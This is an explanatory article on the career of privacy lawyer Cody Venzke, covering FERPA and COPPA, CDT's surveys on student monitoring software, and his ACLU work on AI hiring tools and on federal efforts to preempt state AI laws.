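# The career of Cody Venzke, from the Center for Democracy & Technology to the ACLU

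## Education, early legal posts and the laws on student data

Cody Venzke is an American lawyer who works on privacy, surveillance and artificial intelligence. He is a senior staff attorney in the Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a nonprofit that defends civil liberties in court and before legislatures. Staff attorneys there mainly litigate and give legal advice. Descriptions of Venzke often use the title senior policy counsel, which the ACLU now lists as his former post. Policy counsel try to shape laws and agency rules through analysis, written comments, coalition letters and meetings with legislators. Before the ACLU, he worked at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit in Washington, on student privacy and civic technology (the data and software that public bodies use to serve people).

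Venzke's biographies do not give dates for his jobs, but WashingTech Podcast's *Protecting Your Child's Privacy at School with Cody Venzke* (2021) gives his title at CDT as of September 2021. The earliest article on his ACLU page is from August 2023, so he had probably joined by then.

| Post | Employer | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Senior staff attorney | ACLU, Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project | In post by June 2026; start not stated |
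| Senior policy counsel | ACLU, National Political Advocacy Department | Start not stated; ended by June 2026 |
| Senior counsel | CDT | Not stated |
| Policy counsel | CDT | In post in September 2021; start and end not stated |
| Attorney advisor | Federal Communications Commission | Not stated |
| Honors attorney | Federal Communications Commission | Not stated |
| Law clerk | Judge Julio M. Fuentes, Third Circuit | Not stated |
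| Law clerk | Judge Jan E. DuBois, Eastern District of Pennsylvania | Not stated |
| Litigator | An international law firm | Not stated |
| Mathematics teacher | A public high school in Houston | Not stated; before his legal career |

Venzke's clerkships and his work at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) came before CDT, and his time at the law firm apparently did too. The only source for the order of these earlier jobs is me.sh's *Cody Venzke*, an unsigned profile of uncertain reliability, which puts the clerkships before the FCC. It does not include the law firm in that order, so the table may not be chronological.

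### From Iowa to the FCC

Venzke grew up in rural Iowa, according to Competition Policy International's *Cody Venzke*, a biography from his CDT years. He graduated from St. Olaf College, a liberal arts college in Minnesota, and taught mathematics at a large public high school in Houston through Teach For America, a nonprofit that recruits graduates to teach in schools in low-income areas. This is the only school job on his record, though he later spent years working on issues involving student data.

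He then earned his law degree at Stanford. The only record of him there that does not come from a biography is Stanford Law School's *Class of 2014 Graduation* (2014), which lists him as secretary of the Stanford Public Interest Law Foundation, a student group, for 2013–14. His name is not among that year's JD graduates or on the 2016 list that Stanford Law School (2016) printed. A JD normally takes three years, so a student who held office in 2013–14 would usually have graduated in 2014, 2015 or 2016, which makes 2015 the likely year. This is an inference, and he could have finished later if he took leave or added a second degree. If he did graduate in 2015, his time at the law firm, two clerkships and two FCC titles all fit into about six years, because he was at CDT by September 2021.

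At the law firm, Venzke worked on the litigation team for clients in "emerging technologies such as clean energy, medicine, and media." The profile on me.sh names the firm as Paul Hastings, but his other biographies don't name it. None of them identifies a case.

Venzke clerked for judges at two levels of the federal courts. Law clerks research the law for judges and help draft their opinions. Judge DuBois sat on the federal trial court for Philadelphia and the surrounding counties. Judge Fuentes sat on the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which reviews the decisions of federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands.

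The FCC regulates broadcasting, telephone, cable and satellite communications. Its attorneys advise the agency and help write its rules and decisions. Much of that work follows a fixed sequence in which the FCC publishes a proposed rule, accepts public comments and then replies to those comments, reviews the record, and adopts final regulations, often in a document called a Report and Order. Competition Policy International and the WashingTech Podcast list Venzke's FCC title only as attorney advisor, while his ACLU page and me.sh profile also list honors attorney, a title associated with a program for early-career lawyers. The honors post may have come first, but no biography gives the order of the titles or the bureau where he worked. Later, at the ACLU, he presented an argument to the FCC about the extent of its powers.

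Venzke also took cases pro bono. He represented tenants facing eviction and helped people apply for U visas, which let victims of certain serious crimes stay in the United States if they help the authorities investigate or prosecute. Two of the biographies from his CDT years also mention support for litigation "to ensure criminal defendants receive adequate representation under the Fifth Amendment." The right to a lawyer in a criminal prosecution comes from the Sixth Amendment, so the lawsuit may have relied on the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, or the biographies may contain an error. The ACLU page does not mention this litigation.

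Venzke is admitted to practice in California but is not a member of the District of Columbia bar, so in Washington he can practice only before federal agencies and federal courts, or under a DC lawyer's supervision.

Almost all of this early history comes from text that Venzke or his employers supplied. Competition Policy International and the WashingTech Podcast printed nearly the same sentences about his legal work, so they do not independently confirm each other. There is no particular reason to doubt the account, but it lists only employers and kinds of client and gives hardly any detail about what he did for them.

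### FERPA: the records that schools keep

Two federal laws recur throughout Venzke's career, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). On the podcast Margin of Thought, he told host Priten Soundar-Shah that, roughly, FERPA covers a child's data in school and COPPA covers the online platforms a child uses outside it.

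A school or university that takes funds from the US Department of Education must follow FERPA's rules on "education records," which are records about a student that the school, or someone acting for it, maintains. The act gives parents certain rights over those records and restricts whom the school may show them to. The parents' rights pass to the student at 18, or on entering college if that comes sooner.

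FERPA's central right lets parents see everything the school maintains about their child, not just the permanent file in the office, within 45 days of asking. This includes records stored by a company whose software the school uses. Venzke described schools that send parents to the company, which then sends them back to the school. Under FERPA the school cannot avoid its duty that way. Parents can also ask the school to correct a record they believe is wrong, and can demand a hearing if it refuses.

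By default, a school needs a parent's written consent before it releases information that identifies a student. Removing the student's name does not always exempt a record from this rule. Venzke gave the example of a record describing the only Native American student in the fifth grade, whom anyone at the school could identify.

The act makes a long list of exceptions, each with its own conditions. A school may release records for certain studies meant to improve teaching, or to comply with a court order or subpoena. Education authorities may bring in outside representatives to audit or evaluate a program, under a written agreement that limits the purpose and requires them to destroy the data afterward. Government agencies have no general exception, although Venzke has found that many people believe they do. A police department, a health agency or the immigration service has to fit within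 one of the specific exceptions.

The exception for "school officials" matters most for educational technology. In its plain sense, it lets a teacher or vice principal see a student's file without asking the parents each time. The Education Department widened it to include outside contractors, so a school can give student data to the company that provides its grade book or video lessons without collecting hundreds of consent forms. The contractor must be doing work that the school would otherwise give to its own employees, and the school must keep direct control over how the contractor uses and maintains the records. The contractor may use the data only for the purpose for which the school released it, and may not pass it on without authorization.

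Venzke dated this change to 2011 and recalled a fierce public argument about it, but the date is probably wrong. The Department appears to have added contractors to the exception in a December 2008 rule. Its 2011 rule, which was also contentious, mainly loosened the terms for audits and evaluations. The two rules are easy to confuse because both let more people see student records without parental consent.

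FERPA leaves each school to decide what counts as a legitimate educational purpose. The school must tell parents each year what criteria it uses to decide who is a school official and what interest justifies access. It must also hold its vendors to FERPA's terms. That duty stays with the school even when a vendor advertises its product as "FERPA compliant," since the Department of Education runs no certification program. Many states thought this was too weak and passed laws that bind vendors directly. These laws generally follow California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act of 2014, which bars companies from using data from school services for targeted advertising.

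A parent who thinks a school has broken FERPA can complain to the Education Department but cannot sue under the act. The Supreme Court ruled this way in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* in 2002 (Venzke gave the year as 2001). The plaintiff was a student at Gonzaga, a private university in Washington State, who wanted to become a schoolteacher. A university employee overheard a conversation suggesting that he had committed sexual misconduct, looked into it, and discussed the allegations with the state office that certifies teachers, identifying him by name. He sued, claiming in part that the university had released information from his records without consent. FERPA contains no right to sue, so he relied on Section 1983, a civil rights statute that allows lawsuits against people who violate federal rights while acting under state authority.

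A jury found for him, but the Supreme Court threw out the FERPA part of the award. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the act's disclosure rules instruct the Secretary of Education not to fund institutions that have a "policy or practice" of releasing records improperly. The rules concern an institution's general conduct, not its treatment of a particular student. Congress had also set up a process inside the Department for handling complaints. The Court concluded that the disclosure rules created no individual right that could be enforced under Section 1983.

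That leaves the Department to enforce FERPA, but its main penalty, cutting off a school's federal money, is so severe that it is hard to use. Venzke said the Department had advised schools at length on how to follow the law but had never brought an enforcement action against one. He said this was starting to change under the Trump administration, which was using the law for purposes he called unorthodox. In March 2025, for example, the Department opened FERPA investigations into the state education departments of California and Maine over whether schools were keeping information about students' gender identity from parents.

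### COPPA: the data that websites collect

COPPA imposes duties on companies that run commercial websites and online services directed to children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, writes the rules and enforces them. Congress passed the act in October 1998, not in 1999 as Venzke stated, and the FTC's first rule took effect in April 2000.

Venzke gave Nickelodeon and Disney as examples of sites that COPPA covers, and contrasted them with general-audience sites such as ESPN or the New York Times. The contrast is broadly right, but a general-audience service also comes under COPPA when it actually knows that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. This is one reason so many services ask for a date of birth at sign-up and turn younger children away.

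The act's core requirement is parental consent. With a few narrow exceptions, before the operator of a covered service collects any information from a child, it must contact a parent, explain what information it wants and how it will use it, and get consent by a method reasonably likely to show that the person responding is the parent. The parent can later review the information collected and have it deleted.

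Besides getting consent, an operator must not require a child to provide more information than is reasonably necessary to take part in a game or other activity. Venzke sees this as an early form of data minimization, a rule that a service may collect, use and share only the personal data it needs to provide what the user asked for. In his example, a weather app can use a phone's location to make a forecast but should not sell it, and a puzzle game does not need the location at all. The FTC moved its rule closer to data minimization in 2025. Operators now need separate parental consent before they disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service, and they may not keep the data indefinitely.

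COPPA's protections end when a child turns 13. From then on, the law does not require a parent's permission or give the teenager any special rights, so a 13-year-old's own agreement is enough under the statute. Other laws, including state privacy laws, may still apply. Venzke would later criticize this cutoff, among other features of COPPA.

FERPA and COPPA can also apply to the same app. Suppose a school signs up a class of ten-year-olds for a reading app. The school gives student records to a vendor, so FERPA applies, and the school will probably rely on the school official exception. The app also collects data online from children under 13, so COPPA applies to the company. For years the FTC has let schools give COPPA consent on parents' behalf, as long as the company uses the data for the school's educational purposes and for no other commercial purpose. The FTC had proposed adding this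 arrangement to its formal rule, but left it out of the 2025 amendments because the Education Department was planning changes to its FERPA regulations and the FTC wanted to avoid conflicting rules.

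## Student privacy and civic technology at the Center for Democracy & Technology

CDT, founded in 1994, works on technology policy in Washington and Brussels with a staff of lawyers, technologists, academics and analysts. In *Elizabeth Laird to Lead CDT's Expanded Student Privacy Advocacy*, CDT announced that Laird would lead its Student Privacy Project, which the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative partly funded. Venzke's first title at CDT was apparently policy counsel in that project. The title appears in an undated Competition Policy International biography, which is probably early because it calls a treatise he was contributing to "forthcoming."

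Venzke had joined CDT by April 5, 2021, when he and Laird filed *Comments of the Center for Democracy & Technology* (2021) with the FCC. It is the earliest dated CDT document known to carry his name. By May he was policy counsel in the Equity in Civic Technology Project, which covers governments' use of data and technology generally.

Venzke's ACLU biography lists his last CDT title as senior counsel, but in June 2022 the education news site EdSurge quoted him as CDT's "senior policy counsel." The ACLU later gave him the same title, so the title alone does not identify his employer. CDT credited him on a report in August 2022, and he probably left within the next year.

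### How schools watch students online

Student activity monitoring software lets schools see what students write, search for or view on devices and accounts. In *Student Activity Monitoring Software* (2021), CDT described programs that filter websites, record searches and browsing history, open students' email and messages, and show a teacher each student's screen in real time. Some let the teacher close a browser tab or take over the keyboard. Other programs use an algorithm to scan messages and documents for worrying words, and automatically alert the school when it finds them.

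How much the software captures depends on where the school installs it. A program that scans the school's cloud storage covers every student with an account and can read private journals students keep there. A program on a school laptop can also record browsing and open applications at any hour, but only for students who use one. DeVan Hankerson Madrigal, CDT's research manager, told EdSurge that students who cannot afford their own device may face "two layers of monitoring."

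CDT saw the monitoring of school devices as a civil rights problem. About two-thirds of rural, low-income, Hispanic and Black students relied on those devices, according to polling that Laird and Venzke cited in their FCC comments of December 2021. Families with more money could avoid some of the monitoring by buying their own computers. In CDT's *Sustained Surveillance* (2021), one district administrator gave "I'm not your parent" as the reason for not monitoring students' own computers.

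Venzke and Hannah Quay-de la Vallee, a senior technologist at CDT, set out the wider case in *Closing the Homework Gap While Protecting Student Privacy* (May 2021). Because it has only two authors, the paper is among the clearest evidence of Venzke's own thinking at CDT. It began with the 15 to 16 million American students without broadband at home. Schools trying to connect them had to collect data on families, share it with internet companies and hand out laptops, and each step created a privacy risk.

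Their main example of monitoring was software that the Minneapolis school district bought to scan students' emails, chats and files for references to sex, drugs and violence. It searched for phrases such as "kill me," but it also disproportionately flagged words connected with LGBTQ+ students. Venzke and Quay-de la Vallee called the vendors' claims of effectiveness largely unproven. They also worried that mistakes would harm students of color and students with disabilities, whom schools already suspended and expelled at disproportionate rates.

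They recommended that schools limit monitoring rather than end it. They wanted schools to look at total network traffic where possible instead of each student's activity, and to have a person review an algorithm's decision before it harms a student. They also recommended that schools not switch on a laptop's camera or microphone remotely without a parent's explicit consent. On Margin of Thought in 2026, Venzke discussed poorly vetted AI surveillance tools in schools.

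### Does federal law require this monitoring?

Some schools said they had no choice but to monitor students online. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 (CIPA) applies to schools that receive discounts on internet service through E-Rate, an FCC program for schools and libraries. The act requires these schools to monitor "the online activities of minors" but does not define monitoring.

In the April 2021 comments, Laird and Venzke asked the FCC to read the word narrowly. Their best evidence was a disclaimer Congress passed with the act, which says that nothing in it requires "the tracking of Internet use by any identifiable minor or adult user." They took tracking to include gathering data about a person's online activity, which a company might combine with other data to draw inferences about them. Software that logs a named student's searches seems to fit that description. They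 also quoted Senator Patrick Leahy, who in the debate over the bill had described teachers and parents walking around a room and looking over children's shoulders.

This is a good argument about what the law requires, but the disclaimer doesn't forbid tracking, so a district that wanted the software for safety reasons could have kept it even if the FCC had agreed. A clear statement would mainly have helped schools that bought the software in case the law required it. Laird and Venzke also pointed out that the FCC did not let schools spend its money on complying with CIPA. A school that believed it needed expensive software to comply might therefore turn down federal help with laptops and internet connections.

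The FCC then applied CIPA to devices that schools distributed under its pandemic fund. Laird and Venzke tried again in December, in comments on a new program that discounted broadband for low-income households. They acknowledged that CIPA did not apply to that program, but argued that the proceeding was still a good opportunity to clarify the rule because a student's privacy at home now depended on which program had paid for the connection.

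The same filing addressed the privacy of school meal records. A household could qualify for the broadband discount if a child received free or reduced-price school meals, but a record of who gets those meals also reveals family income and use of public benefits. Many high-poverty schools serve free meals to everyone and no longer collect applications. Laird and Venzke proposed that internet companies confirm only that a child attended such a school. The family would then get the discount without the company needing a file on the family's finances.

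Laird's and Venzke's names are on the cover of both sets of comments, so Venzke can fairly share the credit. CDT also sent the Education Department comments about students of color and students with disabilities. The WashingTech Podcast linked to those comments on the page for its interview with Venzke, but the link does not show that he wrote them.

### The interviews and surveys of 2021

CDT released two studies of student monitoring on September 21, 2021. For *Online and Observed*, its researchers interviewed nine staff members from five local education agencies between April and June, according to Government Technology's *New Research Probes Surveillance of Students' Online Activities*. Madrigal led this work, and the co-authors apparently included Venzke.

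The interviews helped explain why schools monitored students, though nine participants were too few to establish how common each reason was. Several officials said they were complying with CIPA, which supported the concern that Laird and Venzke had raised in April. Others wanted to catch signs of suicide or violence. One official chose not to publicize the monitoring for fear that students would take sensitive conversations elsewhere.

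For the second study, CDT surveyed 1,001 teachers of grades 3–10, 1,663 parents and 420 high school students online in June. Eighty-one percent of the teachers said their school used monitoring software. Seventy-one percent reported it on school-issued devices and 16 percent on personal ones. Among teachers at schools with monitoring, a quarter said it stopped outside school hours and 30 percent said it ran all the time.

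At schools with monitoring, 58 percent of students agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas because they knew the school was monitoring them online. Eighty percent said they were more careful about what they searched for. Schools may want some of that caution, but it could also stop a depressed student from looking for help.

Sixty-six percent of teachers and 62 percent of parents nevertheless agreed that the benefits of monitoring outweighed concerns about student privacy. The California School Boards Association noted in *Reports highlight concerns with increased monitoring of student activity online* that 78 percent of teachers and 75 percent of parents also agreed that monitoring kept students safe by identifying problematic behavior. Half of the students were comfortable with the software and about a quarter were uncomfortable.

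Support was much higher among parents who knew their child's school used the software (72 percent) than among those who said it did not or were unsure (43 percent). CDT suggested that people might get used to monitoring. Another possible explanation is that schools adopt the software where parents already want it, and a single survey can't show which explanation is right.

The survey report lists no authors, so it is best credited to CDT. Venzke presented the research with Madrigal at a conference session run by CoSN, an association for school technology leaders, and then discussed it with EdSurge. He said that harm to students' mental health "may actually" counterbalance some of the promised safety benefits.

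Andrew Moore, a school technology chief at the same session, described a compromise in his Boulder, Colorado, district, which let teachers control students' Chromebooks during the school day and turned that function off afterward. In the same article, the privacy consultant Amelia Vance warned that the software often flags far more students than it correctly identifies, but she also feared that a loss of trust could undermine monitoring that was valuable or legally required.

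CDT used the release to press Congress for a change to CIPA or a clarification from the FCC. Organizations including the ACLU signed its coalition letter, which cannot be credited to Venzke personally. CDT's *Members of Congress Release New Report on Risks of Student Activity Monitoring Software* reported that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Edward Markey also recommended clarifying the act in 2022, after questioning four monitoring companies.

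### *Hidden Harms*

The 2021 work had left open whether monitoring got more students into trouble. CDT took up that question in a second survey, reported in *Hidden Harms* (Laird et al., 2022). This time Venzke was a named author, along with Laird, Hugh Grant-Chapman and Quay-de la Vallee.

CDT surveyed 1,008 teachers, 1,606 parents and 860 students in May and June 2022. Only 400 of the students answered the questions on monitoring. According to the research slides for *Hidden Harms* (2022), 89 percent of teachers said their school monitored students, up from 84 percent in 2021. CDT had recalculated the 2021 figure from 81 percent to exclude elementary schools, which it dropped from the 2022 survey.

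The headline finding concerned discipline. At schools with monitoring, 78 percent of teachers said that the software had flagged students for breaking school rules, while 54 percent said that it had led to a referral to a counselor, therapist or social worker. Fewer teachers, 59 percent, said that students had actually been disciplined, according to a CDT release that Global EdTech republished. That is only five points above the figure for referrals. Teachers' accounts of their schools' aims are stronger evidence for CDT's view, since 70 percent named discipline as a use of the software and only 47 percent named mental health crises.

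In its summary of *Hidden Harms*, CDT reported that 44 percent of the teachers said monitoring had led to police contact with students. CDT also wrote that, at schools with after-hours monitoring, 37 percent of teachers said law enforcement received the after-hours alerts directly. The survey's wording was broader, covering outside partners "focused on public safety," with the police and immigration enforcement as examples.

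Students answered for themselves and for people they knew:

| What students reported about themselves or another student | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring revealed someone's sexual orientation or gender identity without consent | LGBTQ+ students | 29% |
| | Other students | 9% |
| Police or another adult made contact over a suspected crime | LGBTQ+ students | 31% |
| | Other students | 19% |
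| Someone got into trouble because of monitoring | Hispanic students | 55% |
| | Black students | 48% |
| | White students | 41% |

The racial figures come from THE Journal's *Nonprofit Groups Say ED Must Address Inequitable Harms* (2022). They fit CDT's argument, but they cover only 400 students, so each racial group was small and the seven-point gap between Black and white students could easily be due to chance.

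None of these percentages measures how often a harm occurs. One police visit in a school of 2,000 is enough for every teacher to answer yes, and many students can know the same classmate whose sexuality the software exposed. LGBTQ+ students may also know more LGBTQ+ classmates, which would raise their figure even if the software treated everyone alike. CDT also did not compare similar schools with and without monitoring, or check the answers against discipline records. The surveys give good reason to think these harms happen, but they cannot show how much monitoring adds to them or how many suicides and attacks it prevents.

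Adults' overall opinion of monitoring barely changed. In 2022, 68 percent of teachers and 63 percent of parents still thought its benefits outweighed the privacy concerns. Seventy-three percent of parents and 63 percent of students were comfortable with monitoring during school hours, but only 48 percent of parents and 30 percent of students were comfortable with constant monitoring.

### The appeal to the Office for Civil Rights

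CDT released *Hidden Harms* with a letter to the Education Department's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces laws against discrimination in schools. Fifteen organizations, again including the ACLU, signed the letter, dated August 2, 2022. They asked the office to explain how civil rights law applied to monitoring, condemn unlawful uses and announce that it would act against violations.

The coalition relied on laws against discrimination by race, sex and disability. Its main theory was disparate impact, under which a practice that falls more heavily on a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended that effect. It also argued that software programmed to flag words about such a group might amount to disparate treatment, or direct discrimination. The choice of agency mattered because the government could still enforce the disparate-impact rule under Title VI, the law on race discrimination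 in federally funded programs. Private plaintiffs have been unable to sue under that rule since the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*.

Venzke helped write the report cited as evidence in the letter, but there is no basis for crediting him with the letter itself. Laird and Alexandra Reeve Givens, CDT's president, spoke about the research in CDT's press release.

### Two legal treatises

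Venzke also wrote for practicing lawyers, contributing to the California Lawyers Association's treatise on the California Consumer Privacy Act, a 2018 law that gives Californians rights over the data businesses hold about them. His topics included the right to opt out, which lets consumers tell a business not to sell their data, and the rules on recordkeeping and staff training. The treatise had probably appeared by September 2021, when his WashingTech Podcast biography no longer described it as forthcoming.

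His ACLU biography also calls him "an author" of a LexisNexis treatise on education data and student privacy, probably *Data Privacy in Education: Complying with FERPA and State Laws*. This identification is based on the subject, because the publisher's page lists no authors or publication date. His co-authors and his share of the writing remain unknown.

The book's contents closely match his work at CDT. Its 12 chapters cover the sharing of student records with police, health services and benefit programs, and the book also analyzes every state's student privacy laws. The first chapter is called "FERPA in Context: Privacy as a Civil Right."

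## Senior policy counsel at the ACLU

Venzke probably moved from CDT to the ACLU between August 2022, when *Hidden Harms* came out, and August 23, 2023, when the ACLU published an article by him.

Venzke joined the National Political Advocacy Department, which advocates for the ACLU's positions before Congress and the executive branch. Bryan Moose, a legislative assistant there, works on subjects ranging from national security to reproductive rights and voting, according to the ACLU. Senior policy counsel have narrower portfolios. Jenna Leventoff, for example, covers free speech and access to communications tools, according to her ACLU biography.

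Venzke worked on bills for a comprehensive consumer privacy law, which would cover most businesses, and on keeping AI safe and free of discrimination. He also continued his CDT work on children's privacy and the use of data by public bodies. The National Fair Housing Alliance listed him as a speaker at a 2025 symposium on AI. His ACLU page includes a January 2025 article on Kash Patel, then the nominee for FBI director.

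Venzke also appears on the website of the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which in its *Impact Report 2023* (2023) called itself the only human rights organization working full time on sexual freedom. The listing was online by May 2024, but it repeats his ACLU biography without giving a role or date at Woodhull. The foundation's team pages include outside advisers and supporters, so the listing does not show that he worked there. His work as a technology lawyer at the ACLU may connect him to the foundation through internet censorship, which is one of its causes.

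### AI in hiring

Venzke wrote the August 2023 article *How Artificial Intelligence Might Prevent You From Getting Hired* with Olga Akselrod of the ACLU's Racial Justice Program. They argued that automated hiring tools can worsen workplace discrimination, even though vendors market them as objective.

Many employers use tools trained on records of their own workforce and past hiring. If managers used to pass over women or Black applicants, the software can learn to do the same. It can also pick up on details that have nothing to do with the job but can stand in for race or sex. Akselrod and Venzke gave the example of a résumé screener that linked success to being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse.

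Other tools are meant to measure personality through questionnaires, games or recorded interviews. Akselrod and Venzke wrote that many jobs do not require traits such as extroversion, and that testing for them can screen out people with autism or depression. They were "extremely skeptical" that anyone could measure personality accurately from mouse clicks, tone of voice or facial expressions.

Applicants often don't know that an employer is using these tools. A disabled applicant may therefore not know to ask for a different test, and a rejected applicant may never suspect discrimination.

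Akselrod and Venzke wanted employers to abandon high-risk tools, have outsiders test any other tools for discrimination, and tell applicants about the tools they use. Civil rights law already covers hiring by software, so the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could set standards and bring cases without waiting for Congress. They also described bills that would require employers to explain automated decisions, assess their tools' effects or meet new rules against discrimination.

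The article is better at explaining how discrimination could happen than at showing how often it does. Akselrod and Venzke cited reports that 70 percent of companies, and 99 percent of the Fortune 500, used "AI-based and other automated tools" in hiring. Those figures may include companies using quite simple software, and they don't measure how many applicants the software rejected.

The article quoted the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 bill that Congress did not pass, as an example of a new rule against discrimination. The bill would also have preempted, or overridden, many state privacy laws, so preemption was already an issue in Venzke's field two years before he wrote about it at length.

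### Trump's first weeks back in office

Akselrod and Venzke wrote together again in *Trump's Efforts to Dismantle AI Protections, Explained*, published on February 11, 2025. President Trump had repealed President Biden's main executive order on AI and ordered a review of Biden's directive on AI in national security. He had also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to rewrite its rules on how federal agencies use AI.

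Akselrod and Venzke thought the Biden measures were modest. The measures included public disclosure, a chief AI officer at each agency, and regular tests of whether a system was accurate and complied with civil rights law. They warned that without such checks, the government would repeat known failures, such as wrongly cutting people's benefits or flagging them for fraud.

Some of those protections survived in OMB's replacement guidance, issued in April 2025, which kept the chief AI officers and required testing for the uses of AI with the greatest effect on people. The February article had been too pessimistic on this point. Venzke welcomed the guidance in an ACLU press release, saying that agencies must first make sure AI is "up to the task, fair, and safe." However, it covered only the government's own use of AI and did not replace the advice for private companies that agencies had begun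 to remove from their websites.

The day before that article appeared, the ACLU published one about federal spending with Venzke's byline, which the news site Davis Vanguard reprinted as *Trump's Attempt to Unilaterally Control State and Local Funding Is Dangerous* (2025). The administration had tried to freeze federal grants and loans across the country. The article's central claim was that a president cannot withhold money Congress has approved unless Congress agrees. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who asks Congress to cancel spending may hold the money for 45 days, but must release it if Congress does not act.

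Several courts temporarily blocked the freeze, according to the ACLU of Florida's copy of the article. The act has since proved hard for private groups to enforce. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion in foreign aid, reasoning that the act probably barred the aid groups' lawsuit.

### From the AI moratorium to the AI Action Plan

States had begun to regulate AI in areas such as housing, education, employment and credit, while Congress had done little. In 2025 Republicans in Congress used a budget bill to propose a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate's version made compliance a condition of receiving certain broadband funds. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

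Three weeks later, on July 23, the administration released its AI Action Plan. It recommended that OMB and other agencies "consider a state's AI regulatory climate" when awarding "AI-related" funds, and limit funding that a state's rules might make less effective. It also recommended that the FCC evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere with its work under the Communications Act of 1934. The administration added that states should remain free to pass prudent laws that did not unduly restrict innovation.

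Venzke responded for the ACLU the same day, saying Trump was "acting beyond any statute passed by Congress" and trying to do alone what the Senate had just rejected. He also criticized plans to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate from the government's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for developers. Another provision would require federal contractors' AI systems to be "free from top-down ideological bias," which he feared could restrict those systems' output about race or gender.

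The statement called the administration's actions "unlawful," which was premature because the plan only made recommendations. Venzke was more careful in *Trump AI Action Plan Raises Legal Questions, Potentially Violates Constitution*, an essay that Tech Policy Press published on July 31, 2025. He acknowledged that the plan had no legal force until agencies carried it out, and that its legality would largely depend on how they did so.

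### Would the plan have much effect?

Some commentators expected the plan to have little effect because they thought that few federal funds were "AI-related" and that a state law would matter only if it hindered a federally funded program. Venzke conceded that the plan was written this way but thought officials could stretch its terms. "AI-related" might include computers in schools, rural broadband or local cybersecurity. A law might "hinder" a program merely by slowing it down, which could put privacy laws and zoning rules for data centers at risk. "A whole slew of funding might be in the crosshairs," he told CFO Dive.

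He based this prediction on the administration's record of taking back money from New York over immigration policy and from universities over student protests. That record was a good reason to expect a broad reading, but his legal case depends on one. If a state banned AI diagnosis in hospitals and an agency then denied it a grant to buy AI diagnostic software, the condition would clearly relate to the grant's purpose, and one of his main objections would fail.

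The administration argued that state laws should be limited because companies cannot easily follow what Trump called "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes." SiliconANGLE's *Trump pushes back against states regulating AI with executive order* (2025) reported the White House's view that this burden would fall heavily on startups and that a single federal framework would help the United States stay ahead of China.

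Venzke objected that the administration would remove state protections without replacing them with federal ones. His essay did not address the cost of complying with many different laws. Both concerns can be valid, and a federal law with strong protections could meet both, but only Congress can pass one.

### Conditions on federal money

Venzke's first legal argument rests on the Spending Clause of the Constitution. It lets Congress attach conditions to the money it offers states, even to encourage policies that it could not order them to adopt. The Supreme Court compares this arrangement to a contract, in which a state must know what it is agreeing to. Two of the resulting limits matter here:

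- The federal government must give clear notice of a condition when it provides the money.
- The condition must relate to the purpose of the money.

Venzke argued that the plan did not give states adequate notice, because it would let agencies judge their AI laws after the states had already accepted funds. A state could not have known about that condition when it took the money, and it could not easily work out what the condition required because the administration had not defined an unacceptable AI law. This argument is strong for existing grants but weaker for new ones, because an agency can put a clear condition in the grant terms and let each state decide whether to accept.

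He argued that "unencumbered" AI development is unrelated to the purpose of many of the programs at risk, such as school funding. However, courts have loosely applied the requirement that conditions relate to a program's purpose. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, reasoning that both the money and the condition served safe travel. A government lawyer could try to draw a similar link between AI and broadband.

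Another objection applies even to new and clearly worded grants. In *Dole*, Congress itself had written the condition. A legal analysis in Just Security argued that Congress had never authorized the Action Plan's conditions, so agencies would be taking over its power to decide how to spend federal money. Venzke had made a similar point in his July 23 statement, but his essay concentrated on notice and purpose.

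### The FCC's authority over AI

The second argument concerned the Communications Act, the statute that governs Venzke's former employer, the FCC. Congress has given the agency power over particular technologies, mainly telephone service, cable television, and the radio spectrum used for broadcasting, cell phones and Wi-Fi, and AI is not among them. Venzke told Engadget, for its article *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan*, that claiming authority over AI would extend the act "beyond all recognition." A Georgetown Law commentary quoted the phrase and added that such a reading would make the FCC a general internet regulator.

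Courts have often stopped the FCC from regulating newer technologies. Venzke's most recent example was a January 2025 federal appeals court ruling that struck down the agency's net neutrality rules, which required broadband providers to treat all internet traffic equally.

An agency that cannot regulate a technology generally cannot stop states from regulating it either. The federal appeals court in Washington applied this principle in 2019 when it threw out the FCC's blanket ban on state net neutrality rules, which the FCC had issued after giving up most of its authority over broadband.

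The main precedents on the other side concern phone calls over the internet. Some courts ruled that states could not regulate these services because federal policy was to leave them unregulated. Venzke replied that internet calling was "inseparable" from the telephone service the FCC oversees. Software that ranks job applicants has no such connection. He also noted that later courts had questioned whether a policy of nonregulation can override state law, a doubt that Justice Clarence Thomas raised in 2019.

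Venzke's argument works well against a general claim of power over AI, but less well when AI is used in phone calls. In 2024 the FCC ruled that the federal robocall law covers AI-generated voices, so a state law about those calls could conflict with rules the FCC does have the power to make.

Venzke ended the essay by asking Congress to hold oversight hearings with state officials, including Republicans who had opposed the moratorium. He also wanted OMB to be open about any new funding conditions and the FCC to consult the public before making rules.

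### What happened after the December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. A draft had leaked in November, and the White House had apparently paused it while Congress again failed to pass a moratorium, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). The final order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also made both of the Action Plan's ideas more concrete, so it is a useful test of Venzke's arguments.

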